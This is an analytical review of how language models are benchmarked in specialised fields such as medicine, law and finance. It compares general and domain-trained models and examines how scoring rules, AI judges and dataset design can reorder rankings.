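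In the other test, the models had to decide whether a term was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. UltraMedical labelled too many terms as jargon, including "tablet" and "addiction". Of the 368 cases that only UltraMedical got wrong, 367 were errors of this kind.

The way Keng and Sun chose the ordinary terms weakens this second result. All of the terms came from a list that experts had marked as hard for people with at most a seventh-grade education. They relabelled a term as ordinary when software rated its medical definition as close enough to a non-medical dictionary definition. Some of UltraMedical's "errors" may therefore match the experts' labels. The study is good evidence that this medical model had no advantage in vocabulary, but not that medical training made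 its vocabulary worse.

Keng and Sun also measured how much each internal component contributed directly to the answers. On the definition test, the same four components were the most accurate in both models. UltraMedical seemed to rely too heavily on some components that favoured the answer "jargon", and reweighting its components raised its score on the second test from 53.1% to 56.1%. The extra training may therefore have changed how heavily the model uses existing knowledge more than where it stores that knowledge. However, the method does not measure indirect effects between components, and the study covers only one pair of models.

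Some components that helped to identify medical jargon also helped to identify materials-science jargon. On the materials-science task, two of them scored 77% and 74% on their own, against 74% for the whole model, but they were close to chance on ordinary yes/no questions. A general model may therefore have some ability to recognise technical language that is not specific to one field.

### When the dataset matters more than the field

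In *NER-D*, Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026) tested four models on entity recognition, the task of finding and labelling items such as people, drugs or laws in a text. They used 13 German datasets from nine fields. Without examples or extra training, the models did about as well on agriculture and archaeology as on Wikipedia and political text. Scores could differ more within a field. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, scored 0.561 on one medical dataset and 0.281 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

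Law had the lowest scores, partly because of legal language and partly because of how the datasets were split and labelled. One dataset, on public services, requires information from a whole document, but the researchers had split the documents into single sentences. Some of its labels also cover several clauses. Another dataset, on court decisions, divides similar entities into fine categories, and the models often assigned one entity to several of them.

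Scoring rules also affected the results. Under exact matching, a model got no credit for marking "the European Court" when the answer key had "European Court". When Brinner and colleagues accepted near matches, average scores rose from between 0.43 and 0.51 to between 0.61 and 0.66. A buyer who saw only the exact-match scores might blame unfamiliar vocabulary for low scores that were partly due to small differences such as an extra "the".

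No model was best on every dataset. According to the results table, GPT-5.4 mini led on six datasets, Gemma 4 12B on three, and Qwen 3.5 9B and Ministral 8B on two each. Ministral was first on the court decisions and last on the public-service documents, so even a ranking from another legal dataset would have been a poor predictor. Fine-tuning on each dataset raised the three open models' averages from between 0.430 and 0.507 to between 0.731 and 0.747. This removed much of the difference between them, as in the train-before-test experiment.

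## From exam questions to professional work in medicine and finance

Differences in training and vocabulary can change a model's rank even when the task stays the same, and moving to a specialised field usually changes the task as well. General leaderboards rely heavily on short questions with known answers, while a hospital may want a model to summarise patients' records, and a bank may want it to draft credit memos.

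An exam question about a sick patient typically gives the relevant symptoms and test results and lists a few possible diagnoses. A doctor starts with much less information and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop testing, and then explain the plan to the patient. A model that answers the exam question well may still do one of these other tasks badly.

Suppose Model A identifies the right treatment in 90% of cases, both on an exam and in a hospital, and Model B in 85%. When they identify the right treatment, A writes an adequate discharge summary 70% of the time and B 90% of the time. When they don't, their summaries are inadequate. A then produces adequate summaries in 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of cases and B in 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%. A scores 5 points higher than B on the exam but 13.5 points lower on the summaries, so the hospital should choose B to write them.

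### How well medical exams predict clinical results

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, measured how well benchmark scores predict results on clinical tasks. They searched for studies published between January 2023 and January 2025 and kept 168 that compared at least three language models. These studies provided 702 results for 85 models on 195 tasks. For each task, they correlated the models' results with their scores on 15 benchmarks, nine medical and six general, then averaged the correlations across tasks, giving more weight to tasks with more cases. The table shows seven of the benchmarks.

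| Benchmark | Content | Average rho with clinical results | Average tau with clinical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 0.588 | 0.520 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 0.540 | 0.464 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 0.539 | 0.487 |
| HumanEval | Computer programming | 0.524 | 0.465 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.518 | 0.444 |
| PubMedQA | Medical research abstracts | 0.390 | 0.322 |
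| MMLU Anatomy | Anatomy | 0.297 | 0.257 |

MedQA was the best of the 15 predictors of clinical results. However, a test of school arithmetic predicted them about as well as MedMCQA did, slightly better by rho and slightly worse by tau, and a programming test did almost as well. The two worst predictors, PubMedQA and MMLU Anatomy, are both medical.

The tau values are easier to interpret as the share of model pairs that a benchmark ranks in the same order as a clinical task. That share was about 76% for MedQA, 74% for MedMCQA and 73% for GSM8K. GSM8K contains no medicine, so it presumably predicts clinical results because both depend on general ability. MedQA seems to measure much of the same ability, since it correlated more strongly with the general benchmarks (average rho 0.867) than with the other medical ones (0.809).

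MedQA's usefulness varied with the clinical task:

| Clinical task | Average rho with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending or assessing treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.52 | 7 |
| Managing a patient's care over time | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from clinical texts | 0.28 | 13 |

MedQA scores were worst at predicting performance on information extraction, where a model must find particular facts in a given text. This is plausible because an exam mostly tests what a model remembers and how it reasons about a short case. A hospital that wants a model to catch a drug allergy on the fourth page of a record would learn little from licensing-exam scores.

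MedQA's average rho also varied with the source of the questions. It was 0.76 with tasks taken from specialist board exams and 0.54 with tasks based on descriptions of patients. For answer format, it was 0.60 with multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 with tasks that people graded. Format alone therefore seems to explain less of the variation than what the model has to do, although the two are hard to separate because the studies did not vary them one at a time.

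### Weak points in the clinical comparison

The studies compared an average of only 3.6 models per task. With three models and no ties, rho can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so each task provides very little information. If models were ordered at random, an average over 13 such tasks would have a standard error of about 0.17. The gap between diagnosis (0.70) and information extraction (0.28) is about two standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real. The gap between diagnosis and long-term care (0.48) is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

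Rho is also lower on average when it is calculated from only a few models. Kim and Yoon contrast MedQA's 0.588 with the much higher correlations between benchmarks, but they calculated those from larger groups of models. If scores are normally distributed, the level of agreement that gives a rho of 0.81 across many models gives an average of only about 0.68 across three or four. Kendall's tau does not have this problem. MedQA's average tau was 0.664 with the other medical benchmarks and 0.520 with clinical tasks, which means it ranked about 83% of model pairs in the same order as the other benchmarks and about 76% in the same order as the clinical tasks. Exams predict clinical results less well than they predict other exams, but the difference is smaller than the rho values suggest.

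Kim and Yoon collected benchmark scores from published sources, but 42.4% of the medical scores and 40.6% of the general ones were missing. They estimated the missing scores from each model's scores on other benchmarks of the same kind. When they tested the method by hiding known medical scores, the estimates were off by only about two points on average. But estimating MedMCQA scores from MedQA scores makes the two tests look more alike, which makes the medical benchmarks harder to compare.

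The word "clinical" also fits many of the results only loosely, since 66% came from multiple-choice tests and 39% from quizzes or board exams. To that extent, the study compares one exam with another, and the correlation with hospital work may well be lower. But some tasks had as few as 20 cases, and the noise in such small tests would make the benchmarks look like worse predictors than they are. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

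The models are also old. About half of the results came from GPT models, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were among the best. The study does not cover later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### When medical questions have no answer key

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and ran all the tests themselves instead of combining published scores. They evaluated 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks. Nineteen of the benchmarks have answers that software can check, such as multiple-choice questions and medical calculations. The others are open-ended and include answering patients' questions about their medicines and writing up clinical notes. Other AI models graded those answers.

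Warner and colleagues ranked models by how often each outscored the others, averaged across benchmarks. They ran 12 models on the open-ended tests, and eight of these also ranked in the top 12 on the checkable tests.

| Model | Rank on checkable tests | Rank on open-ended tests (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 |
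| GLM 4.7 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 7 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 8 | 3 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 11 | 4 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first of eight models on medical questions with checkable answers but eighth on open-ended medical tasks. A new calculation from the published scores gives a rank correlation of −0.14 between the two kinds of test across these models, so the first ranking did not help predict the second. The correlation is low partly because the comparison covers only leading models, which restricts the range of scores. Adding the two smaller models with published scores on both kinds of test raises it to 0.24, and a full set of strong and weak models would probably raise it further. But a hospital choosing among leading models would be comparing roughly these eight, and the one ranked first on exam questions would have been a poor choice for open-ended tasks.

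An OpenAI model helped grade every open-ended benchmark, usually alongside one from Google or xAI, and OpenAI's models came first, second and fourth. If AI judges give higher scores to answers written in the style of their own developer's models, that could account for some of OpenAI's lead.

It would not account for Gemini's fall. Without the four OpenAI models, Gemini would still be only fifth of eight on the open-ended tests. Among the five non-OpenAI models in the table, the two rankings disagree even more, with a rho of −0.70. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the second judge on many of the benchmarks, and any such effect from it should have helped Gemini.

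Judges from different companies may still share a bias, for instance towards long or confident answers. Warner and colleagues also noticed that some judges had enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. This helps when the judge is right, but it makes the score depend partly on the judge's knowledge. Physicians would have to grade the same answers, without knowing which model wrote them, to show how much of the reordering reflects better medical answers.

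Even *Medmarks* covers only text and, as the paper acknowledges, consists mainly of single questions and answers. In some tasks, though, a model gathers information over several turns. The benchmark also tests several medical models, such as Baichuan M3, whose scores are evidence about whether training for one field helps.

### Ranking models for banking work

Finance has fewer public tests of professional work. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, tried to address this by reusing general benchmarks. Hudson, who works at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, sorted 452 public benchmarks into 41 work activities from a US government catalogue of occupations, such as "Analyzing Data or Information", and then linked those activities to 38 areas of banking, such as payments or regulation and compliance. The data cover 288 models and date from June 2026.

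Each benchmark first receives a weight:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is high when the ten best recent models have widely spread scores. Coverage is the share of recent models with a score on the benchmark, and recency measures how new those models are. Each factor runs from 0 to 1 and the weight is their product, so one low value is enough to make a benchmark nearly irrelevant. For example, values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 give a weight of only 0.054.

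Hudson then treats each benchmark as a set of matches between pairs of models. Every model starts with the same rating, and after each match its rating changes by

32 × weight × (result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Between two equally rated models, the expected result is 0.5. The winner therefore gains 16 points on a benchmark with a weight of 1, but less than 1 point on the benchmark with a weight of 0.054. A model's score in an area of banking is the average of its ratings, on a common scale, for the relevant activities.

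Hudson compared the models' overall ranking with their rankings in four areas of banking, including customer management and market operations. The rankings differed more in some areas than in others, and Hudson concluded that buyers should screen models on the areas they need. The advice is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence that banking work itself changes the ranking, because most of the benchmarks are unrelated to banking.

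The scores for trade banking, for instance, depend entirely on one activity, "Analyzing Data or Information", which draws on 87 benchmarks. Only four of these are clearly financial, and many of the others are mathematics tests. The wholesale trading scores depend only on the same activity, so every model has the same score in both areas. The scores for "Product Specific Fulfillment" come from "Assisting and Caring for Others", whose 21 benchmarks include HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. A model may therefore rank differently there because of how well it answers health questions.

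The overall ranking is also an average of all the work activities, including those used for each area, so some agreement between the overall and area rankings is built in. Missing scores may reduce that agreement. Hudson relies on published results, many from the models' own developers, who don't all report the same tests. A model can therefore move up or down because its rating in one area depends on a different selection of benchmarks and opponents. The matches also ignore margins, so a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20.

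Hudson compared four weighting methods to check whether the choice of weights mattered, and their rankings agreed at above 0.90 on average across four areas of banking. The rankings are therefore fairly stable, but they can still be a poor guide to credit analysis. Hudson acknowledges that specialised tests of finance and compliance are scarce, and recommends using the scores to shortlist models and then testing those models on the actual task.

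### Different skills and scoring rules within finance

Tests written for finance provide more direct evidence. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compares models' ranking by average accuracy with their ranking on each skill. The table gives the mean rank correlation across skills.

| Benchmark | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
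| Corporate finance | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Personal finance | 0.80 | 0.64 |

A good average ranking is therefore a fairly good guide to most skills, especially for commercial models. In corporate finance, the median correlation between a single skill and the average was 0.90 for these models. This was higher than the mean, which suggests that a minority of skills had much lower correlations. A bank that needs one of those skills could choose the wrong model by relying on the average, even though the whole test is about corporate finance. The correlations are biased upward because the average includes the skill it is compared with, and downward because each skill has fewer questions than the whole test, which adds noise.

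Changing the scoring rule can reorder models even when their answers stay the same. Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FINCHAIN*, wrote 290 templates for financial problems, such as calculating compound interest. A program fills in the numbers and works out the correct result of every step. The benchmark then scores each answer in two ways. The simpler score counts the final answer as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. The other is mainly about the working:

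combined score = 0.9 × step score + 0.1 × final-answer score

For the step score, software matches the model's steps to the reference steps. A step earns credit only if its result is right, and earns more if its wording is close to the reference step's.

Among 13 leading models, GPT-5-mini had the highest combined score but ranked eleventh on final answers. GPT-4.1 ranked first on final answers and eighth on the combined score. Two models did much worse than the rest on both measures. Among the other 11, models that ranked higher on one measure tended to rank lower on the other, with a rank correlation (rho) of −0.79, newly calculated from the published scores.

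The gaps behind this reversal are small, with these 11 models within 2.1 points of one another on the combined score and within 4.4 on final answers. Several of the models are also closely related, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, so they provide less evidence than 11 unrelated models would. When financial experts graded 100 answers from five models of very different quality, their ratings of the working and of the final answer were correlated with a rho above 0.94. Good working and correct answers therefore usually go together, and the scoring rule matters most when models are close in quality.

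The models with the highest combined scores may not reason better. The top two, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, also shared the most wording with the reference solutions, so their scores may be higher partly because they write more like the answer key. A bank whose auditors need to follow every calculation has good reason to score the working, but it should check that the score measures sound working rather than similarity to the reference wording.

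### Six models in four fields

Few studies compare the same models in several fields using the same kind of task. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) is one that does. An AI model used one-line descriptions to write 25 questions in each of four fields. Six models answered the questions, and judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored the answers. The table gives each model's rank.

| Model | All four fields | Clinical reasoning | Legal analysis | Code explanation | Mathematics |
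|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Gemini Flash had the best overall average but ranked first only in legal analysis. Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that a general leaderboard would lead users to the wrong model in three of the four fields. That is true if only first place counts, but Gemini Flash never ranked below third, so someone who chose it for every field might have lost very little, depending on the gaps in score. GPT-4o mini ranked first in two fields but would have been a much worse choice for mathematics.

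The average tau between fields was only 0.19, and most of the disagreement involved mathematics. When recalculated from the published ranks, tau averages −0.02 for the three pairs of fields that include mathematics and 0.47 for the other three. Clinical reasoning and legal analysis reached 0.60, so their rankings agreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models. This fits the evidence from multiple-choice exams, where the rankings in medicine and law were much closer to the general ranking than the ranking in college mathematics was.

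Twenty-five questions per field is a small sample. When the researchers redrew the questions at random 2,000 times, Gemini Flash ranked first in legal analysis every time, and GPT-4o mini ranked first in clinical reasoning 88% of the time but in code explanation only 60% of the time. Redrawing cannot show how the models would rank on questions from a different author.

In the four-field comparison, GPT-4o mini came first in clinical reasoning and GPT-3.5 Turbo came last. But in another of their experiments, a clinical test with 40 generated questions, the two practically tied, with GPT-4o mini scoring 0.864 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.873. This raises doubts about the clinical ranking. If two clinical tests from the same system can differ this much, some of the differences between fields are probably noise as well.

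The questions may also be unrealistic. One sample question from a drug-interaction test describes a pregnant woman taking oral contraceptives. Patients' records do contain odd combinations, but a doctor would start by questioning this one, while the question is only about how the drugs interact. Newly generated questions avoid contamination, but someone who knows the field should read them before anyone relies on the ranking.

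The evidence for the AI judges is mixed too. On science questions with known answers, their scores agreed well with correctness (rho 0.86). On summaries, their scores had a correlation of just 0.23 with a standard automatic measure of quality. That measure is imperfect, but legal analysis is more like writing a summary than answering a science question, so the science result may not carry over to law.

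The 1,800 scores amount to three for each of the 600 answers, so each judge also scored answers from its own developer's models. The three models that ranked first in a field all came from the judges' developers. In three related tests, Apartsin and Aperstein found no consistent sign that a judge favoured its own developer's model, with effects of at most 0.04 in either direction, but they do not report the same check for the four-field comparison. The six models are small or old by now, so their ranking matters less than the method, which a buyer could repeat with current models and better questions.

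### How accurate current systems are

A model that ranks several places lower in a specialised field may still be very good at the work. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science*, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of collaborating clinical experts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It can ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results arrive, so its task is much closer to a doctor's work than answering an exam question is.

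EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a study tested Microsoft's AI diagnostic system on 304 complex cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on more ordinary cases from emergency departments.

| | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% with reference materials, 22% without | 47% |

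The AI system was more than twice as accurate as physicians with reference materials on the complex cases. It was nearly as accurate on the emergency cases as on the complex ones, so its success does not depend on the rare conditions that medical journals tend to publish. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that an earlier version had reached up to 85% accuracy on the journal's cases in June 2025.

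The comparison has limits. The physicians worked alone, while hospitals would often send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. Their accuracy on the complex cases rose by 14 points when they could use textbooks and online references, so the human result depends heavily on the test conditions. All the cases were simulations, and the study did not measure whether patients would have received better treatment.

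Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, some of which used real emergency department cases.

These results measure how well models perform but provide little evidence about how rival models rank. A hospital would still need to choose carefully even if every system on its shortlist diagnosed more accurately than a physician working alone, because the systems might rank differently on diagnosis than on writing discharge summaries. Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

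## Whether training a model for one field helps

Microsoft designed its diagnostic system for medicine, and other developers sell models and tools specialised for hospitals, banks or law firms. The evidence conflicts on whether such systems do better in their own fields than general models, partly because studies use different general models for comparison.

A specialised model can beat the general model it came from (its base model) and still lose to the best general model available. Suppose a general model scores 60 on a medical test, and medical training raises its score to 66. If the best general model scores 80, the training worked, but a hospital that can use any model should choose the general one. The specialised model comes out ahead only if

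gain from specialised training > best general model's lead over the base model

In this example, the gain is 6 points and the lead is 20 points. A developer deciding whether medical training is worth the cost needs to compare the medical model with its base model, while a buyer usually needs to compare it with the best general model.

### Four ways to specialise a system

A developer who trains a model from scratch can choose all of its training text and build a tokenizer for the field's vocabulary, but this is expensive. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training BloombergGPT, a financial model, at $2.67 million, and warns that such a model can quickly become outdated as markets change. A model trained only on financial text may also be weak on other subjects, which is why Bloomberg mixed in general text.

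Continuing to train a general model on text from the field costs much less than training a new one, because the model has already learned the language. But the new training changes the model's parameters, which can damage its earlier abilities. Warner and colleagues noticed that models with medical fine-tuning tended not to follow instructions about the format of their answers. A hospital whose software expects answers in a fixed format might find such a model harder to use, even if it has learned more medicine.

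Task fine-tuning uses labelled examples of one task, such as contracts with the parties' names marked. Developers often train only a small set of added parameters. The gains can be large, but they may not carry over to different kinds of text. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) report that a small, older type of model that only labels names scored 82.70 out of 100 at finding people, organisations and places in financial agreements after training on similar agreements. GPT-4 scored 56.71 with 20 examples in the prompt. The small model scored 17.20 when its training examples came from a general collection instead.

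The fourth method adds a document search and leaves the model unchanged. The developer can then update the system by replacing documents, and users can check the sources. But the model may rely on a poor passage when it would have answered correctly from memory. In *A surprise in the AI world*, published in The Jerusalem Post, the oncologist Ido Wolf writes that restricting models to selected literature and guidelines did not necessarily improve their answers on cancer treatment, and sometimes made them worse. Wolf gives no figures, so this is only an indication of what can go wrong.

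### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg trained from scratch. The company assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text, including news, company filings and web pages, and added 345 billion tokens of general text. Compared with three general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B, the model came first on four of five public financial tasks and a close second on the other.

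Its lead did not last long. Later in 2023, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same five tasks. The table compares the scores, all out of 100.

| Task | Best of the three earlier general models | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 50.25 | 51.07 | 86 |
| Sentiment towards a particular subject | 53.12 | 75.07 | 88.11 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 79.41 | 82.20 | 86.00 |
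| Questions about earnings reports | 36.31 | 43.41 | 76.48 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.98 | 60.82 | 56.71 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. The questions about earnings reports are the most informative, because a model has to find figures in a table and calculate with them. On this task, progress in general models raised scores far more than training on a large collection of financial text did. Financial training had put BloombergGPT 7 points ahead of the best earlier general model, but GPT-4 scored another 33 points higher than BloombergGPT.

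Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, so differences in prompts or test samples might explain a small gap like the one on headlines. GPT-4 may also have seen some of these public datasets in training. Neither problem is likely to explain gaps of 33 to 35 points.

Bloomberg's private tests match its work more closely than the public tests do, and BloombergGPT's lead over the earlier general models was much bigger on them. It averaged 62.47 on five sentiment tasks, while the best of the others averaged 35.76. For news about companies, the scores were 79.63 and 20.98. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test documents, without their labels, were probably in BloombergGPT's training data. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-4 on these private tasks, so the public results don't show whether GPT-4 would have beaten BloombergGPT on them too.

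Training on financial text did not noticeably harm BloombergGPT's general abilities. On BIG-bench Hard, the model scored higher than GPT-NeoX and OPT-66B, the two general models closest to it in size, but lower than the much larger BLOOM-176B.

### Medical models against their own base models

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether medical training improves a model. They compared each of seven medical language models with the general model it was developed from, using 13 sets of medical questions with fixed answers. The models in each pair had the same size and design, so they differed only in the medical training.

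A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, so the researchers chose each model's prompt separately. They tried 11 formats with 10 sets of worked examples and kept the combination that did best on separate validation questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in each difference and counted a win only if the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

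An extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covered ten medical models and added questions about hospital notes. The table shows how often the medical models won, tied or lost across all pairs of models and datasets.

| Questions | Examples in the prompt | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
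| Medical knowledge | 3 | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge, with output restricted to the answer letters | 3 | 11.2% | 74.1% | 14.7% |
| Hospital notes | 0 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Hospital notes | 3 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

In every row, the medical models lost more often than they won. In the second row, where the researchers forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, the medical models' losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, but their wins did not increase. Many of the losses therefore seem to have come from badly formatted or ambiguous answers, which the researchers counted as wrong. Medical training apparently made some models worse at answering in the required form without giving them much new knowledge.

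BioMistral-7B was the only model that beat its base model more often than it lost to it on medical knowledge, both with and without examples in the prompt. However, its base model was weak, and BioMistral-7B's own accuracy was still fairly low. At the other extreme, BioMedGPT-LM-7B did significantly worse than its base model on 92.3% of the knowledge datasets when the prompt included three examples.

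The conclusion depended heavily on the prompting procedure. Without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of the comparisons. The figure rose to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, gave the same prompt to its base model and counted any difference in accuracy as a win. Part of that increase occurred because ties disappeared. But a developer who tunes the prompt for a new medical model and reports raw scores could honestly conclude that it usually beats its base model.

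Some medical models did much better on hospital notes. Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B beat its base model, Llama-2-70B, on 87.5% of the datasets. Med42-v1-70B, which has the same base model, beat it on 75%, and neither medical model lost on any. Both had trained partly on conversations, while Llama-2-70B had no training in following instructions, so their advantage may reflect practice in answering questions as well as medical knowledge. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel did not beat Llama-2-70B on any dataset, although only three of the eight had notes short enough for that test.

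Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test tasks. The medical models then had a statistically significant advantage on knowledge questions, but it averaged only 1.6%. They had no significant advantage on hospital notes.

One likely reason for these small gains is that the base models had already trained on much of the same material. Most of the medical models had trained mainly on papers from PubMed, a public database of medical research, and common training collections for general models also include PubMed papers. By contrast, the general model that Gururangan and colleagues adapted in 2020 had trained on little biomedical text. Training on hospital notes might help more, since they are rarely public, but few of the medical models had used them.

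### Newer medical models

Warner and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2026 with six newer medical models. The table shows the models' win rates (how often each outscored the others) on medical tests with checkable answers.

| Medical model | General model | Medical model's win rate | General model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.376 | 0.321 |
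| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 |

Five of the six medical models did better overall than the general models they were built on, and MedGemma and AntAngelMed also did better on most of the individual benchmarks. Baichuan-M3 was the exception, but it beat its base model on open-ended tasks, by 0.568 to 0.516.

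Two of the gains are less certain than they look. Another table in the same paper lists win rates of 0.489 for AntAngelMed and 0.487 for Ling Flash 2.0, which would cut the difference from 0.035 to 0.002. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and Qwen 2.5 is not, so Baichuan-M2's advantage may come from learning to reason at length rather than from medical training. The three MedGemma results are the clearest evidence that medical training helped.

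In *CareMedEval dataset*, Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025) tested one of the same pairs, MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B, and found almost no difference. Their benchmark has 534 questions from French medical exams in which students read a research article and judge its methods, statistics and limitations. Several answers can be correct, and a model has to select exactly the right set. MedGemma did so on 28% of the questions and Gemma 3 on 27%.

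The study also included two pairs of smaller models. A medical version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 11%, against 10% for the original. The medical model II-Medical-8B scored 13%, against 19% for the general model Qwen3-8B, and this was the only statistically significant difference. Every model received the same prompt, which asked for only the answer letters. This format may have lowered II-Medical-8B's score, as it did for some older medical models.

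Even 534 questions may be too few to detect a modest benefit. Suppose exactly one of two models answers correctly on a fifth of the questions, or about 107. For the difference to be statistically significant, one model would need to answer about 20 more of those questions correctly than the other, a gap of nearly 4 percentage points. If medical training raised accuracy by 2 points, this benchmark would probably not detect it.

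The two studies also tested different skills. Warner and colleagues' collection includes many tests of medical knowledge, and eight of its 30 benchmarks have public training questions that a medical model's developer could have used. Judging whether a clinical trial had enough patients depends more on statistics and careful reading, which training on medical text may improve less. MedGemma could therefore be better than Gemma at recalling medical facts without being better at criticising research.

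### Clinical tools against the leading general models

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three leading general models. They used 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 items from HealthBench and 100 questions that physicians had put to a language model at work. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the MedQA and HealthBench scores.

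| System | MedQA accuracy | HealthBench score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. The differences on HealthBench are much larger. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a panel of three AI models assessed the answers to both benchmarks. Peer reviewers objected that general models may have trained on the benchmark answers, so the researchers added the 100 physicians' questions.

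Twelve clinicians scored the answers to those questions for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer. All three general models scored higher than both clinical tools, which scored about the same as the AI summaries in Google's search results. Two outside experts told Spichak this was the most convincing part of the study, though one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi, said their more fluent, conversational style would give general models an advantage.

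OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It objected to the choice of benchmarks and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The lead researcher, Eric Oermann, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the study because the researchers had not released all the questions.

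*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) soon reported the opposite result. It used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written each answer. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for clinical usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources.

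OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers were independent and had agreed on the design. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin.

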